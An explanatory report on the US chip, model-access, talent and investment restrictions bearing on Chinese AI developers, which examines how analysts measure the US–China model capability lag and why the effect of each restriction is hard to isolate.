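# Which restrictions have slowed Chinese AI? Separating the effects of chips, data, talent and capital

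## Which restrictions bear on Chinese AI developers, and what is each meant to limit?

Since October 2022 the United States has steadily restricted what Chinese companies can obtain to build artificial intelligence. The best-known restrictions cover advanced computer chips. Others cover the machines that make chips, access to American AI models, the movement and work of skilled people, and American investment in Chinese firms. The companies affected range from large internet groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) to specialist laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their models have kept improving, but the best of them still trail the best American ones. Analysts disagree about which restriction, if any, explains the gap.

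An *input* is something a developer needs to build AI models, such as computing power, data, skilled people or money. A *lever* is one kind of restriction that a government or a company can tighten or loosen by itself.

### How developers make a large model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer's computers process text and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. The developer then trains it further on worked examples and graded attempts so that it can answer questions or write software. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which designs and data mixtures work. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes more computing for every answer it gives a user.

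*Compute* is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Most of it comes from AI chips, also known as GPUs. The core of AI work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and GPUs do many of these multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor and keeps it supplied with numbers.

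Data is what the model learns from, such as web text, computer code, material written for the purpose by experts and, increasingly, the outputs of other models. Talent means the researchers who find better methods and the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together. Better methods matter a good deal. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute available for AI grew 4.6-fold a year while better algorithms added a further threefold. Multiplied together, these gains come to nearly 14-fold a year.

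AI developers need capital to pay for chips, data and talent, and DeepSeek illustrates how much they can spend. The laboratory belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which by mid-2022 had already bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced on the market. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $5.6 million, but the figure covers only the final training run. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm cited by CSIS, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, which DeepSeek also uses to run experiments and serve users.

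### The levers and their targets

| Lever | Who imposes it | Input it targets |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | US Commerce Department | Compute |
| Chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory | US Commerce Department | Compute from Chinese-made chips |
| Access to American models | American AI companies, and to a small extent the US government | Data, and the use of the models as working tools |
| Visas | The US president and the State Department | Talent |
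| Work by "US persons" | US Commerce Department | Talent for chipmaking, and so compute |
| Outbound investment | US Treasury | Capital |

The chip controls require American exporters to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, which applies a presumption of denial to most advanced chips bound for China. In October 2023 the bureau extended the requirement to buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters still need these licences. For years, Chinese companies could use foreign data centres to rent chips they could not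 buy, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Controls on chipmaking tools and memory act more slowly. They don't affect the chips a laboratory already has, but they limit how fast Chinese suppliers, chiefly the technology company Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC, can replace Nvidia's chips. Without these limits, controls on chips would become less effective each year as domestic production grew. CSIS treats limiting Chinese substitutes as one of two conditions for the whole policy to succeed, along with ending large-scale smuggling. It judges that export controls can at best slow Chinese efforts to produce substitutes or smuggle chips.

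Private companies impose most of the third set of restrictions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leaves China off its list of supported countries. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that the company tightened its blocking of traffic from unlisted places from 9 July 2024. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), from its rival Anthropic, acknowledged that Chinese companies still reached Anthropic's services, for instance through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic therefore barred any entity more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates, and gave national security as its reason. Individuals can get around the restrictions more easily. Some users in China reach ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude through VPNs, software that disguises a user's location, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.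 The companies' terms count as a restriction on data because they also obstruct distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs.

The US government itself has played a small and unsettled part in controlling access to models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule containing that control, which it formally removed in November 2026. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that the White House had begun to decide which companies get the newest American models, though an official told CNBC that the White House gives no approvals. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October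 the government had neither issued a comprehensive policy against distillation nor used it as grounds to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special licences.

Two quite different rules restrict people. Presidential Proclamation 10043, of May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions have ties to China's "military-civil fusion" programme, which limits who can train at American universities. The US persons rule, of October 2022, bars American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting the production of advanced chips at factories in China without a licence. It is aimed at the engineers who install, service and run chipmaking equipment. Americans can still join Chinese AI laboratories under this rule, so it limits China's compute rather than its AI talent.

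Restrictions on capital came last. An executive order of August 2023 led to a Treasury rule, in force since 2 January 2025, that prohibits Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems, including systems for military use and any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals involving some smaller systems. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so it affects venture capital most, where investors often provide contacts and advice as well as money.

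### From October 2022 to the H200 licences

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security released its first broad controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The chip rule covered products that exceeded both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Officials expected this to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They had not realised that Nvidia could alter finished chips. According to CSIS, the company blew tiny electrical fuses on its A100s to slow the interconnect without reducing processing power, and legally sold the altered chips as the A800. Nvidia then released the H800, a similar version of the newer H100.

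Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. The following October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by changing the thresholds. In the year between the first rule and this one, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, a figure that includes some chips unsuited to AI. DeepSeek's V3 appeared more than a year after the second rule, but it was trained on H800s, which the first rule had allowed.

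Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip with far less processing power, for China. Meanwhile, the Biden administration moved to restrict chip production in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its publication. It added chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory to the controls and extended them to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for certain advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it had issued no replacement by June 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

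The US banned sales of the H20 to China only briefly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, and the company took a charge of several billion dollars on stock it could no longer ship. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode as a sign of how far the rules disrupted the market. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences, and the first followed in August.

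The United States loosened its limits further in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's class. Under its conditions, an American laboratory must test each shipment, exports must not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' facilities in other countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change narrows the performance gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times between the best chips China may receive and those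 that remain off limits.

Few of the chips approved for export were delivered at first. Exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in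 the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that shipments had stopped, without giving a reason, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensing policy remains in place, but Nvidia has no current plans to ship under it.

### Beijing's own restrictions

Some shortages come from China's own government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, just as American licences returned, and admitted the first H200s only in August 2026, under its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American-approved allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November Reuters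 reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would work out at $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. But the reports agree that Beijing was holding back chips that Washington had cleared. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

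How much any of these measures slows a developer depends on the developer's *binding constraint*, the input that would speed progress most if it increased slightly while the others stayed the same. A new investor is of little use to a laboratory that already has money but no chips to spend it on. An H200 licence would likewise add little if a laboratory's existing chips were idle. Since 2022 Washington, Beijing and the American AI companies have all changed their policies, often within months of one another and sometimes in opposite directions. If Chinese AI has advanced more slowly as a result, how much of that slowdown is due to each measure?

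## How far behind are Chinese models, and does the gap measure a slowdown?

Nobody can observe how much the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI, because we can't see how it would have developed without them. Analysts can observe the *lag*, the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Estimates published in 2026 range from about five weeks to eight months, mostly because analysts choose different tests and convert scores into time differently.

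### How analysts turn scores into months

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%, so SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for different eras when it compared open and closed models in August 2026. Epoch AI instead merges many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It uses a statistical method from exam marking to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, even if the models took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 on the scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

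Epoch AI measures the lag on any given day by taking the best Chinese score so far and finding the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 157.3 points in Epoch AI's table. The leading American model had 156.2 until 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore 133 days behind at release, or a little over four months. The lag then grew by a day every day, because no Chinese model in the table had beaten Kimi K3 by mid-August. Epoch AI reports the average lag over all days, which is longer than the lag on release days.

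By this method, the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025 and was never shorter than four. The longest lag, 14 months, came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model that led the index in those years was American. No Chinese model overtook OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, until Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026.

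### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

A later figure from Epoch AI looks better for China. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points (with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11). Analysts often use this gap as a stand-in for the one between the countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The stand-in is imperfect, since Alibaba, for instance, doesn't release the weights of its strongest models, the Max series.

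The American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9), rather than the four Epoch AI estimated. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's generous test for whether an open model has caught up. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of those trials. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew from four months to six. The remaining month could be a matter of timing, because the frontier moves in jumps, one release at a time, while 14 points a year is the slope of a line fitted through almost two years of releases.

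Six or seven months is therefore the better central estimate for that period. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

### Private tests and popularity votes

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. Its method resembles Epoch AI's. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted the capabilities and difficulties to results on tasks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

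DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI-built test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was almost as large on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for which CAISI used a non-public set of questions. CAISI might have a motive to choose tests that make China look weak, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

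*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. Scores on public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, because developers can deliberately train for the test or its questions can leak into the training data by accident.

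CAISI and Epoch AI disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, within a point of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's lag was shorter that spring partly because it was based on a different model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0 and came out four days before V4. CAISI considered V4 the strongest Chinese model it had tested.

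Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a much smaller gap, concluding that the difference between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It relied on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report expressed the 39-point gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing how often one model would be expected to beat another. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

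Arena therefore measures how much users like a model's answers. That matters commercially, but it is a weak guide to performance on the hardest tasks, where voters may be unable to tell a correct solution from a plausible but wrong one. Developers can also game the rating. According to research cited by Stanford HAI, they can test variants privately, and training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena.

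### The argument over Kimi K3

These differences became a public dispute in July 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released a new model, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of them; OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19; and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12.

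In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objected that Moonshot's selection of benchmarks was lopsided. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps with software tools). None tested hacking, biology or long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. The analyst then calculated the lag on two broader measures, the ECI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) added a figure from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

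| Measure | Kimi K3's lag | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
| ECI, against the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| ECI, between trend lines fitted to each country's models | 6.1 months | scaling01 |

Two rows give ranges because Kimi K3 scored between two American models, and the lag depends on which of them it is measured from. The ECI figures used a provisional score of 155.5. Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 is still between the same two models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not change.

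No single number describes Kimi K3 well, because its strengths were so uneven. Estimates in July that it was "weeks" behind were right for web design but not for hacking. According to scaling01, it was level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for GPUs and ahead of every model at designing web pages. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also showed a wide gap in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so about 20 times.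 The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with versions that the public cannot use.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

The newest figure comes from Raschka. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because a month had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which is another reason not to treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same category.

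Other recent measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. UK AISI had put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, and earlier open models six to ten months behind.

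All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 predicted that around 23 December 2026 Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have done so sooner. By 4 November it had passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 had rated Fable 5 about equal to Mythos Preview. This result may overstate Moonshot's progress, because Artificial Analysis's indexes had also shown Kimi K3 closer to the frontier than the ECI did.

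### A lag is not a slowdown

Suppose Chinese developers reach some level of capability seven months after American ones. The slowdown is the difference between that lag and the lag they would have had without the restrictions. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the restrictions did not slow them. If they would have been two months behind, the restrictions slowed them by five months. If they would have been ahead, the slowdown is longer than seven months. The seven-month lag is consistent with all three *counterfactuals*, or accounts of what would have happened without the restrictions.

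The ECI data begin in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule, so they don't show the lag before the controls. Chow recalls that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. If they were right, the lag has fallen steeply while the controls have been in force. That wouldn't show that the controls failed, because the lag might have fallen further without them. As scaling01 points out, following is usually easier than leading, because the leader's models show which directions work. Even with a steady lag, the controls could therefore have had a large effect, if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up.

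The lag can also widen because the leader speeds up, even if nothing changes in China. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

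In a simplified example, both countries' best models gain 14 ECI points a year, and China is seven months behind. The American pace then doubles while the Chinese pace stays the same. The gap in points starts to grow immediately, from 8 to 22 within a year. The lag in time stays at seven months for the first seven months, because Chinese models are still passing levels that American models reached before the change. It then grows by half a month every month, reaching nine and a half months by the end of the year, even though Chinese progress has not slowed.

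Public scores don't yet show the lag widening. Moonshot's lag on the Progress Index fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot made the progress between those releases in about a month less than the leading American models had taken. If the lag widens later, that alone won't show that chip controls caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Restrictions could still contribute, since a laboratory with fewer chips or no access to the best American models may get less of that help.

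The measured lag can also change when companies change what they release or how they train for tests. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Dating American progress by public releases therefore makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for public benchmarks, which also shortens the measured lag.

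Other errors make the Chinese lag look too long. Raschka dates a model from the day its weights become public, but Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after launching the model. Chinese laboratories may also hold back finished models. American developers can train for benchmarks, which lets their models reach a given score before they have the ability it is supposed to show.

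These errors probably vary over time, which makes it harder to judge whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In scaling01's view, Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models. If American companies withhold more of their best work, the measured lag will shrink even if Chinese laboratories are progressing no faster than before.

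## Why is it so hard to tell the effect of one restriction from the effect of the others?

A perfect measure of how much the restrictions together have slowed Chinese AI would not show how much of the slowdown each one caused. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that several explanations of how much each restriction contributed fit the same outcome. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it, because all of those explanations fit that data equally well.

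Suppose there are four restrictions, on chips, model access and data, people, and capital, and each is either on or off. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The effect of the chip restriction is the difference in China's AI progress between two combinations that differ only in that restriction. There are eight such pairs, one for each setting of the other three restrictions, and the effect may be different in each. China is only ever under one combination at a time. Even if the United States had imposed the restrictions one by one, China would have experienced just five of the 16, and AI methods would have changed so much in the meantime that comparing one year with another would mix the restrictions' effects with those of other changes. A comparison country would help, but no country with similar companies, engineers and ambitions has been free of US restrictions. Real restrictions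 can also be partial, as the H200 licences show.

### An example with two levers

Suppose a developer's progress depends only on its compute and on the American model outputs it can train on. Without restrictions, a Chinese developer has 1 unit of each and makes 100 units of progress a year. Chip controls cut its compute to 0.5, and model-access controls cut its usable outputs to 0.6. The progress lost to each control depends on how the two inputs combine.

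Inputs are *complements* if each is of little use without the other. In the extreme case, progress is 100 times the smaller input. Chip controls alone then reduce progress by 50 units, and access controls alone reduce it by 40. Together they reduce it by 50, because compute is the scarcer input and the cut in outputs makes no further difference. Lifting only the chip controls would regain just 10 units, since outputs would then be the limit. Lifting only the access controls would regain nothing.

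Inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can replace the other. In the extreme case, progress is 100 times the larger input. Either control alone does not reduce progress, because the developer can use the other input instead. Both together reduce progress by 40, and lifting either one restores all 40.

A restriction's *first-in effect* is the slowdown it causes when no other restriction is in force. Its *last-in effect* is the slowdown it adds when all the others are in force, which is also the slowdown that disappears if the government drops only that restriction.

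| | Perfect complements | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cost of both levers | 50 | 40 |
| Chip lever, first-in effect | 50 | 0 |
| Chip lever, last-in effect | 10 | 40 |
| Chip lever, Shapley value | 30 | 20 |
| Access lever, first-in effect | 40 | 0 |
| Access lever, last-in effect | 0 | 40 |
| Access lever, Shapley value | 20 | 20 |

An outside analyst could not tell these cases apart by looking at current progress. With both restrictions in place, progress is 50 in the first case and 60 in the second, but that difference is only useful to someone who knows that unrestricted progress would have been 100, and nobody knows that. If unrestricted progress would have been 83 in the second case, progress with both restrictions would be 50 there too. Yet dropping the access controls would regain nothing in the first case and 33 in the second.

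Observing the effects of restrictions introduced one at a time can also mislead. If the inputs are complements and chip controls come first, they appear to cause a loss of 50, and the later access controls appear to have no effect. In the opposite order, access controls appear to cause a loss of 40 and chip controls a loss of 10. If the inputs are substitutes, whichever restriction comes second appears to cause the whole slowdown.

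The order doesn't matter if the effects add up. Economists usually model perfect substitutes this way, by summing the inputs, which is milder than the extreme case above. If progress is 100 times the average of the two inputs, chip controls reduce it by 25 and access controls by 20 in either order, for a total of 45. Anyone who attributes, say, 60% of the slowdown to chips and 15% to talent is implicitly assuming something similar.

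*The Weakest Link*, from the American advocacy group ARI, treats AI inputs as complements. It argues that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input, since chips are useless without electricity, data or people to work with them. This shows that every input is necessary, but not that only the scarcest one counts. Suppose progress is 100 times the square root of the product of compute and outputs. Losing either input entirely would still bring progress to zero, but a developer could partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. In the example, the chip controls would then reduce progress by 29 if they came first and 23 if they came last, a much smaller difference than between the 50 and 10 when only the scarcest input counts.

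Compute and the outputs of other models are probably both complements and substitutes. A laboratory needs chips to train on another model's answers, but good answers can spare it some experiments. The balance may differ between laboratories and change with training methods.

### Why a fair division of blame doesn't say what to drop

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, is one way to get a single number for each lever. It averages a lever's effect over every order in which the levers could have come in. With two levers, that is the average of the first-in and last-in effects. For perfect complements, it is (50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30 for chips and (40 + 0) ÷ 2 = 20 for access. For perfect substitutes, it is 20 each. The shares always add up to the joint effect, which neither the first-in nor the last-in effects generally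 do.

A restriction's Shapley value is its average effect across the 24 orders in which the four restrictions could be added. This average gives a weight of one quarter to the restriction's effect when added first, one quarter to its effect when added last, and one twelfth to its effect in each of the six cases where one or two of the others are already in place. To calculate it, an analyst needs the slowdown under all 16 combinations of restrictions, so the method can divide the slowdown among them only after someone has solved the identification problem.

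Even an exact Shapley value would be a poor guide to policy. It assigns 20 units of slowdown to the access controls in both the complements and substitutes cases, but dropping them would change nothing in the first case and end the entire slowdown of 40 in the second. A government deciding whether to drop one restriction needs to know its last-in effect. The Shapley value averages that effect with the restriction's effects in other orders of introduction, which the government can no longer choose.

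### Stockpiles, delays and leaks

Timing is unreliable evidence of a rule's effect, because buyers who expect the rule can act before it arrives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) lists stockpiling chips among Chinese firms' responses to the controls. A stockpile increases purchases before the rule and delays the shortage after it. If a laboratory holds two years' supply, comparing its models from a year before the rule with those from a year after will show no effect, even if the eventual effect is large.

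Firms may also have anticipated an older restriction. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a US rule of June 2007 that restricted exports of certain goods for military use in China. The government had disclosed a draft in July 2006, and affected firms' imports of the controlled goods were already rising slightly relative to other firms' imports before the final rule.

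Effects can also take years to build. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimated that being on the Entity List reduced Chinese companies' revenue by 35% after one year and 82% after five. Some of the difference may come from a change in the sample, since only companies listed before 2020 had five years of data after listing. Still, a study that stopped after one year could have missed most of the lost revenue.

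A restriction's effect depends partly on how well it is enforced. A rule that smugglers easily evade may have little effect, even if a real shortage of chips would have a large one. Analysts therefore check whether the restricted goods stopped arriving. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, used monthly trade data up to September 2023 and found that American exports of processors to China fell after October 2022. But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so American export figures can miss both legal and illegal shipments.

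Suppliers in other countries may fill the gap too. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean economic institute KIEP, reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5% while Dutch sales rose. The fall was especially large in regions where foreign companies such as Samsung run factories, so it doesn't directly measure how much equipment Chinese chipmakers lost. In the older case, Liu and colleagues found that affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States but by 55.4% from all countries combined.

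Restrictions can affect the evidence about Chinese AI as well as the industry itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that export controls gave Chinese owners a reason to disclose less about their supercomputers, particularly if they contained smuggled chips. Its database covered only 10 to 20% of China's estimated AI computing performance. The paper concludes that its coverage held steady, but if secrecy did reduce the number of known machines, an analyst could mistake that drop for a shortage of compute.

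### Levers that move together

The effects of rules that arrive together would be hard to separate even if the rules took effect immediately and were perfectly enforced. The controls on chipmaking tools and memory, the Treasury's investment rule and the AI Diffusion Rule all came within about six weeks of each other in the winter of 2024–25. A slowdown in spring 2025 could have come from any of the three, or from earlier rules whose effects were only then appearing. The model delays of autumn 2026 are similarly hard to attribute because two restrictions tightened within weeks of each other.

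One restriction can also loosen while another tightens, and the two changes can hide each other's effects. The United States eased its licensing policy for H200-class chips in January 2026. By August it had also ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If Chinese progress had stayed steady over those months, the two changes could have cancelled each other out. The order also made it harder to use American developers as a comparison group, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice and disabled the models for everyone.

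### Inputs that respond to each other

In practice, a shortage of one input can reduce the others, although the example so far has treated compute and model outputs as separate. A laboratory without enough chips may have to limit how many customers it serves, which lowers its revenue. Investors may then value it less, and researchers may prefer an employer where they can run larger experiments. The laboratory would then be short of chips, money and people, although only chips were restricted.

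Suppose the chip shortage reduces a laboratory's progress by 20 units directly and by another 10 through lost investment. The full effect of the chip controls is 30. An analyst who tries to isolate the effect of chips by comparing laboratories with equal investment will find an effect of 20 and attribute the other 10 to capital. Treating investment, revenue and recruitment as separate causes therefore understates the effect of chips whenever the chip shortage itself made them worse.

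Data on blacklisted companies suggest that restrictions on goods can slow innovation by reducing collaboration with American researchers. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), examined patents from about 28,000 Chinese firms, including 182 that the United States had put on the Entity List. The list doesn't forbid Americans from doing research with these firms, but the firms collaborated less with American inventors after they were listed. Their patent applications fell by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality, and the fall came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors before. An analyst who controlled for collaboration could easily have concluded that the Entity List had little effect.

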